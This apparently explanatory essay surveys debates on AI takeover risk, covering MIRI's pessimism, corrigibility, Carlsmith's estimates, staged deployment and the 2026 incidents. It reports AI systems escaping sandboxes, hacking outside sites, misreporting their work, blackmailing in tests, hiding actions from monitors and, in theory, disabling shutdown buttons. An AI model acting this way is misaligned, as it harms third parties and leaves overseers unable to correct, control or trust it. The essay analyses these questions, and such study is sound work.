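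Soares sees the same problem in the agent incidents of 2026. He told Exame that AIs learn tendencies rather than follow instructions, and that training can reward a tendency to cheat. He compares the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans are useful, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. In *AI #178*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise called the July attack on Hugging Face a case of severe misalignment, of the kind LessWrong writers had feared for years.

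The incidents are good evidence that training can produce behavior the developers didn't want, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence's goals would be fatal. Mowshowitz himself says the models "just want to complete tasks", which is a much smaller departure from what people intended than wanting to turn the world into paperclips. People also survived these failures and could learn from them. Soares would say this is only because the AIs were weak. He thinks today's systems are safe because an attempt to destroy humanity would fail.

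A theory is hard to test if it treats an AI's bad behavior as confirmation and its good behavior as deception. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's argument vague and completely abstract. The pessimists have some justification, since a deceptive AI would look the same as a well-behaved one in most tests. But good behavior that can't count against their view also can't support near-certainty of doom, which they have to base on theory and the comparison with evolution.

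Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than evolution because breeders, unlike natural selection, choose the traits they want, check the results and can adjust as they go. Yudkowsky answers in *AGI Ruin* that evolution is the only process we have seen produce general intelligence, and that its one product stopped following the "goal" of reproduction. It is reasonable to give that case some weight, but a single case is weak support for near-certainty.

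### Would there be more than one chance?

Clara Collier's review of the book questions the one-chance argument. She argues that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is a key part of MIRI's story, and that developers will have more than one chance if progress is continuous. *Contra Collier on IABIED* treats these as her two main criticisms and disputes both. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* similarly thinks it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over if developers had three years to work with near-human AIs before any became obviously superintelligent. The commenter would be less critical if MIRI claimed only that the risks are very large.

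One reply in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects stronger rivals to appear later. Its failure would give people a warning. But an AI with a 95% chance would still be in a situation that no earlier AI had been in, so nobody would have tested how AIs behave in it.

Even if progress is gradual, there will be a first moment at which an AI could defeat humanity. But developers could practise beforehand on AIs only slightly weaker than that one, and perhaps get useful help from them, which should improve the odds that the first real attempt succeeds. To remain nearly certain of disaster, a pessimist has to believe that very little of this practice would carry over to the dangerous AI.

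The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* raises another, more philosophical objection, that much of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book only makes sense if machines come to have real wants. Yudkowsky and Soares treat whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a question of how to define the word. The Hinternet replies that the answer affects what we should predict. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right as far as instrumental convergence is concerned. Stockfish defends its queen whether or not it feels anything, and the argument only requires an AI that picks effective actions over a much wider range of situations.

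### Agent foundations

If developers get only one chance, they need to understand a superintelligence before they can experiment on one. This need motivated agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, which became MIRI's main focus in 2013. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a relatively simple core, so very capable AIs should have a lot in common however developers build them. A theory of ideal agents might then help researchers understand superintelligence years before anyone builds it.

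Much of the work concerned embedded agency. Standard theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from its world, like someone playing a video game. The player can know all the rules, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, and its computer is far too small to hold a complete model of that world. It might also rewrite its own code or build a successor, and would then need a way to trust a mind more capable than its own. Even "choose the action with the best consequences" is hard to define for an agent that has to predict its own choice.

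Corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, shows the difficulty more concretely. Suppose an AI expects to achieve a value of *N* if it continues its task and *S* if people shut it down, and that they will press the shutdown button with probability *p*. Its expected value is

(1 − *p*)*N* + *pS*.

If *N* is larger than *S*, the AI gains by lowering *p*, for instance by disabling the button. If *S* is larger, it gains by getting itself shut down. One apparent solution is to give the AI a bonus of *N* − *S* whenever someone presses the button. Its expected value is then

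(1 − *p*)*N* + *p*(*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*.

The probability *p* has disappeared, so the AI no longer has a reason to prevent its shutdown. But it also has no reason to keep the button working or to put a similar button on any new AI it builds. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues found these problems in a more careful version of this idea in 2015. Yudkowsky later wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown.

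It isn't clear how much this failure applies to actual AI systems. The formula describes an agent that maximizes a single quantity, and a chatbot that stops when you tell it to isn't obviously maximizing anything. Yudkowsky thinks this is only temporarily reassuring. He compares training an AI to be corrigible to teaching it arithmetic and then insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The AI might learn to keep the exception on familiar problems, but he expects it to abandon the exception when it applies what it knows about arithmetic to new ones.

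### From research to an international halt

MIRI began a more engineering-heavy research program in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". Yudkowsky still looked for a technological way out in his 2022 list. He argued that if all the leading developers held back, they would only delay the disaster, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. In his view, somebody would have to align an AI well enough to use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His example of such a "pivotal" act was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He said he didn't actually advocate this and used it to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

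Public interest grew greatly in 2023. Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its priority was now public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. Staff disagreed about the change. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, thought MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research because that was what it did best. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers, according to a later MIRI newsletter.

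MIRI also changed how it speaks to the public. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who think a moderate tone preserves access to government and industry. MIRI believes people are tired of carefully tested messages and will respond to someone who says plainly what they think.

An international halt has the same purpose as Yudkowsky's pivotal act, but it doesn't require anyone to align a superintelligence first. Yudkowsky's old objection, that chips are everywhere, also applies to a halt. Soares answers it in his interview with Exame by saying that training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. He wants the United States and China to treat these chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring, and thinks an agreement between the two would be enough to stop everyone else. He would let work continue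 on specialized AI, such as AI for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

The halt would have to last a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think humans at their present level of ability should attempt alignment. They would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to smarter people.

High-doom pessimists don't consider slower development an adequate substitute for a ban. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the "pacing" some AI companies called for in September 2026 would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He supports a bill that Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament that month, which would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the country to seeking a worldwide ban. Support for a ban extends well beyond this camp, and someone who puts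 the risk at 20% could easily favour one. In October 2025, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed an open letter calling for a ban.

Some people who share the worry think a treaty is unrealistic. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government, told Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the Senate would have to ratify a treaty and that nobody yet has the technology to verify China's compliance. They expect the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people, and they want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools. Soares also notes that international agreements often come quickly in a crisis. But by his own argument, a disaster might come too late to help, because it would have to frighten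 both governments while people could still stop the AI.

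## Moderate alignment researchers

Moderate alignment researchers agree with the pessimists that AI could permanently take control away from humanity, and that people would have little hope of stopping a superintelligence with bad goals. But they don't think losing control is close to certain. They expect dangerous systems to develop from systems like today's, with warning signs that researchers can study along the way, so they treat experiments on current models as evidence about later ones.

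### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano named the camp's research program "prosaic alignment" in November 2016. It is the attempt to align prosaic AGI, meaning AGI that developers build with known kinds of machine learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. At the time he claimed only that prosaic AGI had a reasonable chance of happening, above 10%. Developers have since made most of their progress by scaling up neural networks trained on human data, so prosaic AGI looks much more likely now than it did then.

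Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built with known methods, was probably infeasible and that people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that if AGI might be built this way, researchers already knew roughly what they had to align. They didn't know details such as the exact network design, but no alignment proposal was developed enough for those details to matter. He also thought it rash to call the problem unsolvable, because that means ruling out every method anyone might invent. If it were unsolvable, people needed to find out early, since they would then have to rely on agreements not to build such systems.

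Prosaic alignment may still be difficult. Christiano imagined a company run by an AI that had learned through trial and reward to maximize profit. The shareholders would do well as long as they controlled the AI's computers and the law could restrain the company. A more capable AI might escape both limits, and nobody had a ready way to train it to pursue what the shareholders wanted rather than an easily measured number. Developers could agree to hold such systems back, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. He thought humanity would probably cope, but that the chance of a very bad outcome was unreasonably high.

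Christiano gave more reasons for relative optimism in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He thinks any single problem is unlikely to reduce the future's expected value by as much as 10%, so he starts from a low estimate. He also sees several "saving throws", meaning that if one thing goes badly, something else may still prevent a catastrophe. Finally, he sets a lower bar for success than the one he attributes to MIRI. He says MIRI wants a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he wants to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when building them.

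### Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He agrees that there is a good chance AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that there may be no consensus about the danger before it arrives. In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and Covid made him less confident.

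Christiano first disagrees with Yudkowsky about the one-chance argument. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first AI that could overpower us, but rejects the further claim that we can learn nothing about it from earlier failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims. Researchers can, for example, study in advance how an AI might learn to look aligned in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky says that this kind of deception would hide other problems. Christiano replies that solving deception would let researchers study those problems, which hardly matter if deception remains unsolved.

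He still worries about AI companies, because he expects them to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. A commenter on the post countered that many commercial uses might depend on alignment, because nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

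Several other disagreements concern the pace of change. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it can win. Christiano thinks training would select against such an AI, because developers constantly reward systems for doing impressive things. He therefore expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before anyone has one that can design molecular machines. He also expects developers to keep training AIs as they become more capable, so good behavior wouldn't have to survive one enormous jump from weak systems to strong ones.

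Gradual progress would also let AI help with alignment research. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will greatly speed up alignment research as well. He argues that people could check its proposals, because verifying an idea is much easier than coming up with one in almost every field. Yudkowsky doubts that humans could verify such work. Christiano concedes that AI help doesn't eliminate the problem, and the progress he calls "gradual" is still fast by ordinary standards. He thinks that once AI has a large impact, the world will probably take years to become unrecognizable, but it might take only months.

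Christiano says that he states most of these disagreements without argument. He often objects that Yudkowsky is too confident, rather than that he is definitely wrong. For instance, he gives little weight to MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, because he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He thinks we mostly don't know how hard alignment is. That uncertainty is a good reason to avoid a P(doom) of 99%, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 5% and 50%.

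### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He tried to estimate the risk by breaking the argument into steps. The paper concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power would help them. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

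He gives a probability for each premise on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
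| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40%, even though he thinks it would be very difficult to build an AI that never seeks power in any situation. Developers only need one that doesn't do so in the situations it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities and surroundings as well as its goals. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems. On the fifth premise, he points out that a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

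His doubt about the second premise has held up less well. He thought people might do most tasks with collections of specialized systems that make no overall plans, but AI companies are now working hard to build agents.

Carlsmith warns readers to treat the numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The 5% is also a lower bound, because AI could take over even if not all six premises were true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but modest increases in two premises would be enough to reach it. Raising the third and fifth from 40% to 57% gives about 10.4% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.57 × 0.65 × 0.57 × 0.95).

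According to the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, filled in the six premises without first looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. He was a little more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies. By contrast, a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found awfully confident.

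### The dispute over multiplying stages

Small changes to the probability of each premise make a large difference to the product. If all six probabilities were 95%, the product would be about 74%. So someone could accept Carlsmith's six-step breakdown and still be a pessimist.

Pessimists suspect that the method pushes the answer down. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four of the six, the same figures implied a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

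Yudkowsky thinks people who estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of its stages usually make three mistakes. They fail to update enough on the assumption that all the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid extreme probabilities. Even careful people can easily make the third mistake, because if the right answer were 90%, six equal stages would need about 98% each, and few people would be comfortable giving 98% six times.

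Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, makes the same complaint about the 5%. He argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will drift towards 50% per stage, which gives about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. He also shows that the same method can produce a pessimistic answer. If humanity's survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), the chance of surviving is only 22.5%. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, has a related worry that asking how we might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how we might reach a safe state, biases readers towards low estimates.

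Carlsmith replied in the margins of Soares's comments that some arguments really do have many steps. Multiplying, he says, is the right way to find the tiny chance that someone wins the lottery and then gets struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks the arrival of advanced AI, a hard alignment problem and a failure to deal with it are separate enough to deserve separate estimates. He doubts that routes outside his premises make up most of the risk. He also argues that survival doesn't strictly require all three of Soares's conditions, because people might get through with less than 20 years of preparation or with a mediocre research culture.

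Some forecasters also defend the method. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

Carlsmith is right about the arithmetic. If each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, the product is correct however many stages there are. The pessimists' objection is about whether people can estimate such probabilities well, and Carlsmith's and Soares's own figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he had deliberately tried to keep his versions consistent. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He thinks the drop shows that he had fallen for the fallacy himself, which is plausible, but eight percentage points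 are a small part of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 69%.

Most of that gap comes from two premises. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build, while Soares gives 90%. Carlsmith also gives a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a complete takeover, while Soares gives 95%. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's numbers for these two premises, his total would rise from 5% to about 27%.

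### Warning shots

People's ability to contain a failure depends partly on how they respond to earlier, smaller failures, called warning shots in this debate. Carlsmith expects a good number of them. In response, governments might pass laws and make international agreements, and companies might recall products and change their safety practices. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning.

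Soares expects civilization to waste its warning shots. He says Covid was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he bet that the world still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The AI industry has far more money behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would cause an extreme backlash, with research bans and even threats of war. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but he doesn't expect such an attack, because the AI would have to be strong enough to kill that many people and still too weak to kill everyone.

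Carlsmith partly conceded this point too. He said he had been thinking about revising his fifth premise, because worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may tend to be the ones in which it takes over completely.

The incidents of 2026 were much smaller than those Carlsmith and Soares had in mind, but the July attack on Hugging Face showed a failure of control that people could investigate, and by September some AI companies were calling for a slower pace. That fits Carlsmith's expectation a little better than Soares's, though calling for a slower pace is much easier than slowing down. A moderate can also point out that Claude Opus 4's blackmail came to light in testing, which is meant to reveal such behavior.

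### Estimates and policy wishes

Carlsmith at least doubled his estimate within about a year of first publishing it. Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate is also above 10%, but it is more alarming than Carlsmith's revised one because it covers only a decade and counts only extinction. The two estimates come from different people, so comparing them doesn't show that the camp as a whole has become more worried.

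Much of the camp's practical work is on monitoring and overseeing AI systems, which could help even if nobody can verify an AI's goals. The camp has no agreed position on slowing AI down. In 2022 Christiano called "don't build powerful AI" a difficult policy because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed. But he thought governments were much more likely to restrict dangerous AI than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall odds of survival implied. He also thought ordinary political influence was a better plan than having an AI company seize enough power to impose the restrictions itself.

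Some of the people around this camp have since turned to activism. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, is uneasy about this. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he says that people who work for radical policy change often seem to him sloppy in their thinking and too fond of their own slogans. He wants those who take up activism to study its history and guard against these faults. But he also says that radical activism seems very promising, and that moderates' mental habits are not a strong reason to believe they are right.

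## Lab optimists who favor step-by-step deployment

Iterative deployers agree with Christiano and other moderates that people can learn to make advanced AI safe by working on today's systems. They also believe that companies should release AI to the public in steps to find faults early, and that developers who take the danger seriously should be among those building the most advanced systems. Both claims come mainly from companies that sell AI, which is a reason to read them critically but doesn't make them wrong.

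### The case for releasing AI in steps

The standard statement of this view is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). OpenAI wanted to release successively more powerful systems and learn from running them in the real world, to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations. This in effect answers Yudkowsky's one-chance argument, since OpenAI hoped to keep each step small enough for the previous ones to be good preparation.

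OpenAI's first reason was that planning works badly without real-world experience. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it preferred to release something, see what happened and correct it. Gradual release would also give governments time to regulate and workers time to adjust while the stakes were still low. As Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* puts it, people prepare better when they have concrete AIs to think about. Finally, OpenAI said that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. It has since gone further, saying in *Built for broad benefit* that it will need AIs working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment.

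OpenAI's 2023 plan had caveats that its critics sometimes forget. The company said it would operate as if the risks were existential, and would change its approach significantly if release began to do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race. It also thought developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. But it gave no thresholds for changing its approach or slowing down, so outsiders couldn't tell when it should do either.

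OpenAI later began describing AGI as a continuous process rather than a single breakthrough, which makes learning from current products seem even more sensible. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that this view also suits the company's commercial strategy. A company that makes money by releasing models has a strong incentive to believe that releasing them is the safe choice.

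### Why careful developers should lead

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company's founders, who wanted to do safety research, thought they needed to build some of the world's most powerful AI. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself using a written set of principles. If large models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

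Anthropic admitted that it faces a difficult trade-off, because safety-minded research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It says it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

The argument so far supports staying near the front. The argument for leading also assumes that others will build advanced AI anyway, and Amodei makes it most fully in his late 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can inspect them and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that developing AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, a careful company can lower the risk by setting an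 example that its rivals have reasons to copy, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Critics think commercial pressure will overwhelm this effect. In his notes on *Core Views*, Andy Matuschak found no discussion of the incentives on Anthropic's founders, funders and staff, which all push them to go faster. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the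 frontier.

Amodei concedes that there is a "real tension", since a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent when a company is behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if a company can set an example from second place, it doesn't have to race quite so hard to superintelligence.

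The objection is a good one because Amodei's evidence is mostly his own account of what happened inside the industry, and nobody can observe how OpenAI or Google would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed. The assumption that others will build the technology anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company that acts on it adds to the number of companies building the technology.

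### Altman's optimism and Amodei's warnings

Two different outlooks lead to the same policy of building and releasing AI in steps. Sam Altman set out the cheerful one in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". The singularity means the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. According to extracts in TechRadar, Altman thinks that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that our abilities will rise along with the disruption, so "we'll all get better stuff". Mowshowitz's reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, argues that the default outcome is very clearly not fine.

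Altman also wrote that we are "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. That image is odd in a reassuring essay. An astronaut crossing the boundary of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special, and gradual change in AI could likewise pass the point of no return without feeling like a crisis.

Amodei sounds much more worried. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. His 25% chance of things going very badly is well above Carlsmith's revised estimate. He builds AI anyway because he thinks that the risk can be reduced, that authoritarian states must not build superhuman AI first, and that the benefits are enormous. He expects AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years,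 and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Amodei has also promised to stop if he ever concludes that nobody can build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks people can build it safely or how he would find out if they couldn't. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it, because the answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause is about China.

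The camp's members share a qualified yes to question 3, on whether developers can find and fix AI's failures by trial and error. P(doom) is a poor way to identify them, though it separates the two outlooks well.

### What the argument needs

Trial and error works only if people can see the errors. Anthropic itself described this problem in 2023, when it divided the future into three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing methods are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but enough hard work can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and the company's job is to prove this and raise the alarm. The most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so a long run of well-behaved models would be only weak evidence for the optimistic ones.

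The failures also have to be reversible. Early releases met this condition largely because the models couldn't do much. In its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI acknowledged that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. It warned that this period was ending and that it would need reliable safeguards.

Those safeguards need to be more reliable when a missed fault would do more harm. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each with one serious fault, and has a 95% chance of catching each fault in time. Its chance of catching all 20 is about 36% (0.95²⁰). That may be a decent safety record if the company can repair the missed faults later, but it is a terrible one if even a single missed fault could cause permanent harm.

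Finally, people need time to respond. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI models, meanwhile, went in four years from barely writing a line of coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. People still slow AI research down a little. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed human help, and that people still decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems. But automating more of the research, as OpenAI is trying to do, would remove some of these delays.

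### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. This became its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, which had been one of the few commitments outsiders could hold it to. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development. The change follows from the argument for leading, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one.

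Within months, both companies had paused some of their training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The same month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks.

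In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He didn't regret opposing a pause in 2023, when studying AI's dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

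Amodei proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that somebody can check what the companies claim.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would remove most of the benefit of gradual release, since society can't adapt to systems it never sees. Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has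 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes Donald Trump's refusal to slow down and China's complaint about a "Cold War playbook". He also mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale.

Later in September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1 (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). In some tests, Astra misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI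 will still use Astra's base model for later versions.

Anthropic then delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make this wait 60 to 90 days and let regulators block unsafe training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). His proposal is a clear yes to question 5. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks it is far too weak, and he and Bernie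 Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Did the method work?

An iterative deployer can point out that the companies found serious faults while the damage was still small, and acted on them. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own systems. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, and OpenAI repaired them. OpenAI also said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

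The other reading is that the faults affected people who had never agreed to take part in the experiment. OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum and targeted the websites of two US government agencies, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. The September escape came after OpenAI had paused once to strengthen its safeguards. In a pilot review, Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified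 the fixes.

Both readings are partly right, but the incidents are poor evidence for gradual release. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation and the September escape involved a research model, so a company could have followed the 2023 plan perfectly and still had both incidents. Internal testing caught GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company that released a new model only once a decade could have done the same testing. Amodei's proposed law now covers the start of training and use inside the company as well as public release, which suggests he sees that models can be dangerous before they are released.

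Reversibility held up reasonably well in 2026, but probably because, as Soares says, the agents were too weak to do anything worse. Time is the condition most in doubt. If Amodei's forecast is right, the internet could be at risk some time between March and September 2027. Anthropic's delay is about 12% of the shorter of the two periods he hoped for, and it applies to only one company. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report on the delay, adds that both companies kept releasing frontier models in the meantime. Anthropic released its latest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November.

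## The view that AI is a normal technology

Normal-technology skeptics think that most of what matters happens when hospitals, law firms and factories try to use AI, whereas pessimists, moderates and iterative deployers all pay most attention to what happens earlier, inside AI companies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the skeptics' view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

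Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be "normal" and still have major effects. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics" and compares AI to the industrial revolutions. He and Kapoor doubt that AI will become something like a separate species, acting for itself and beyond human control.

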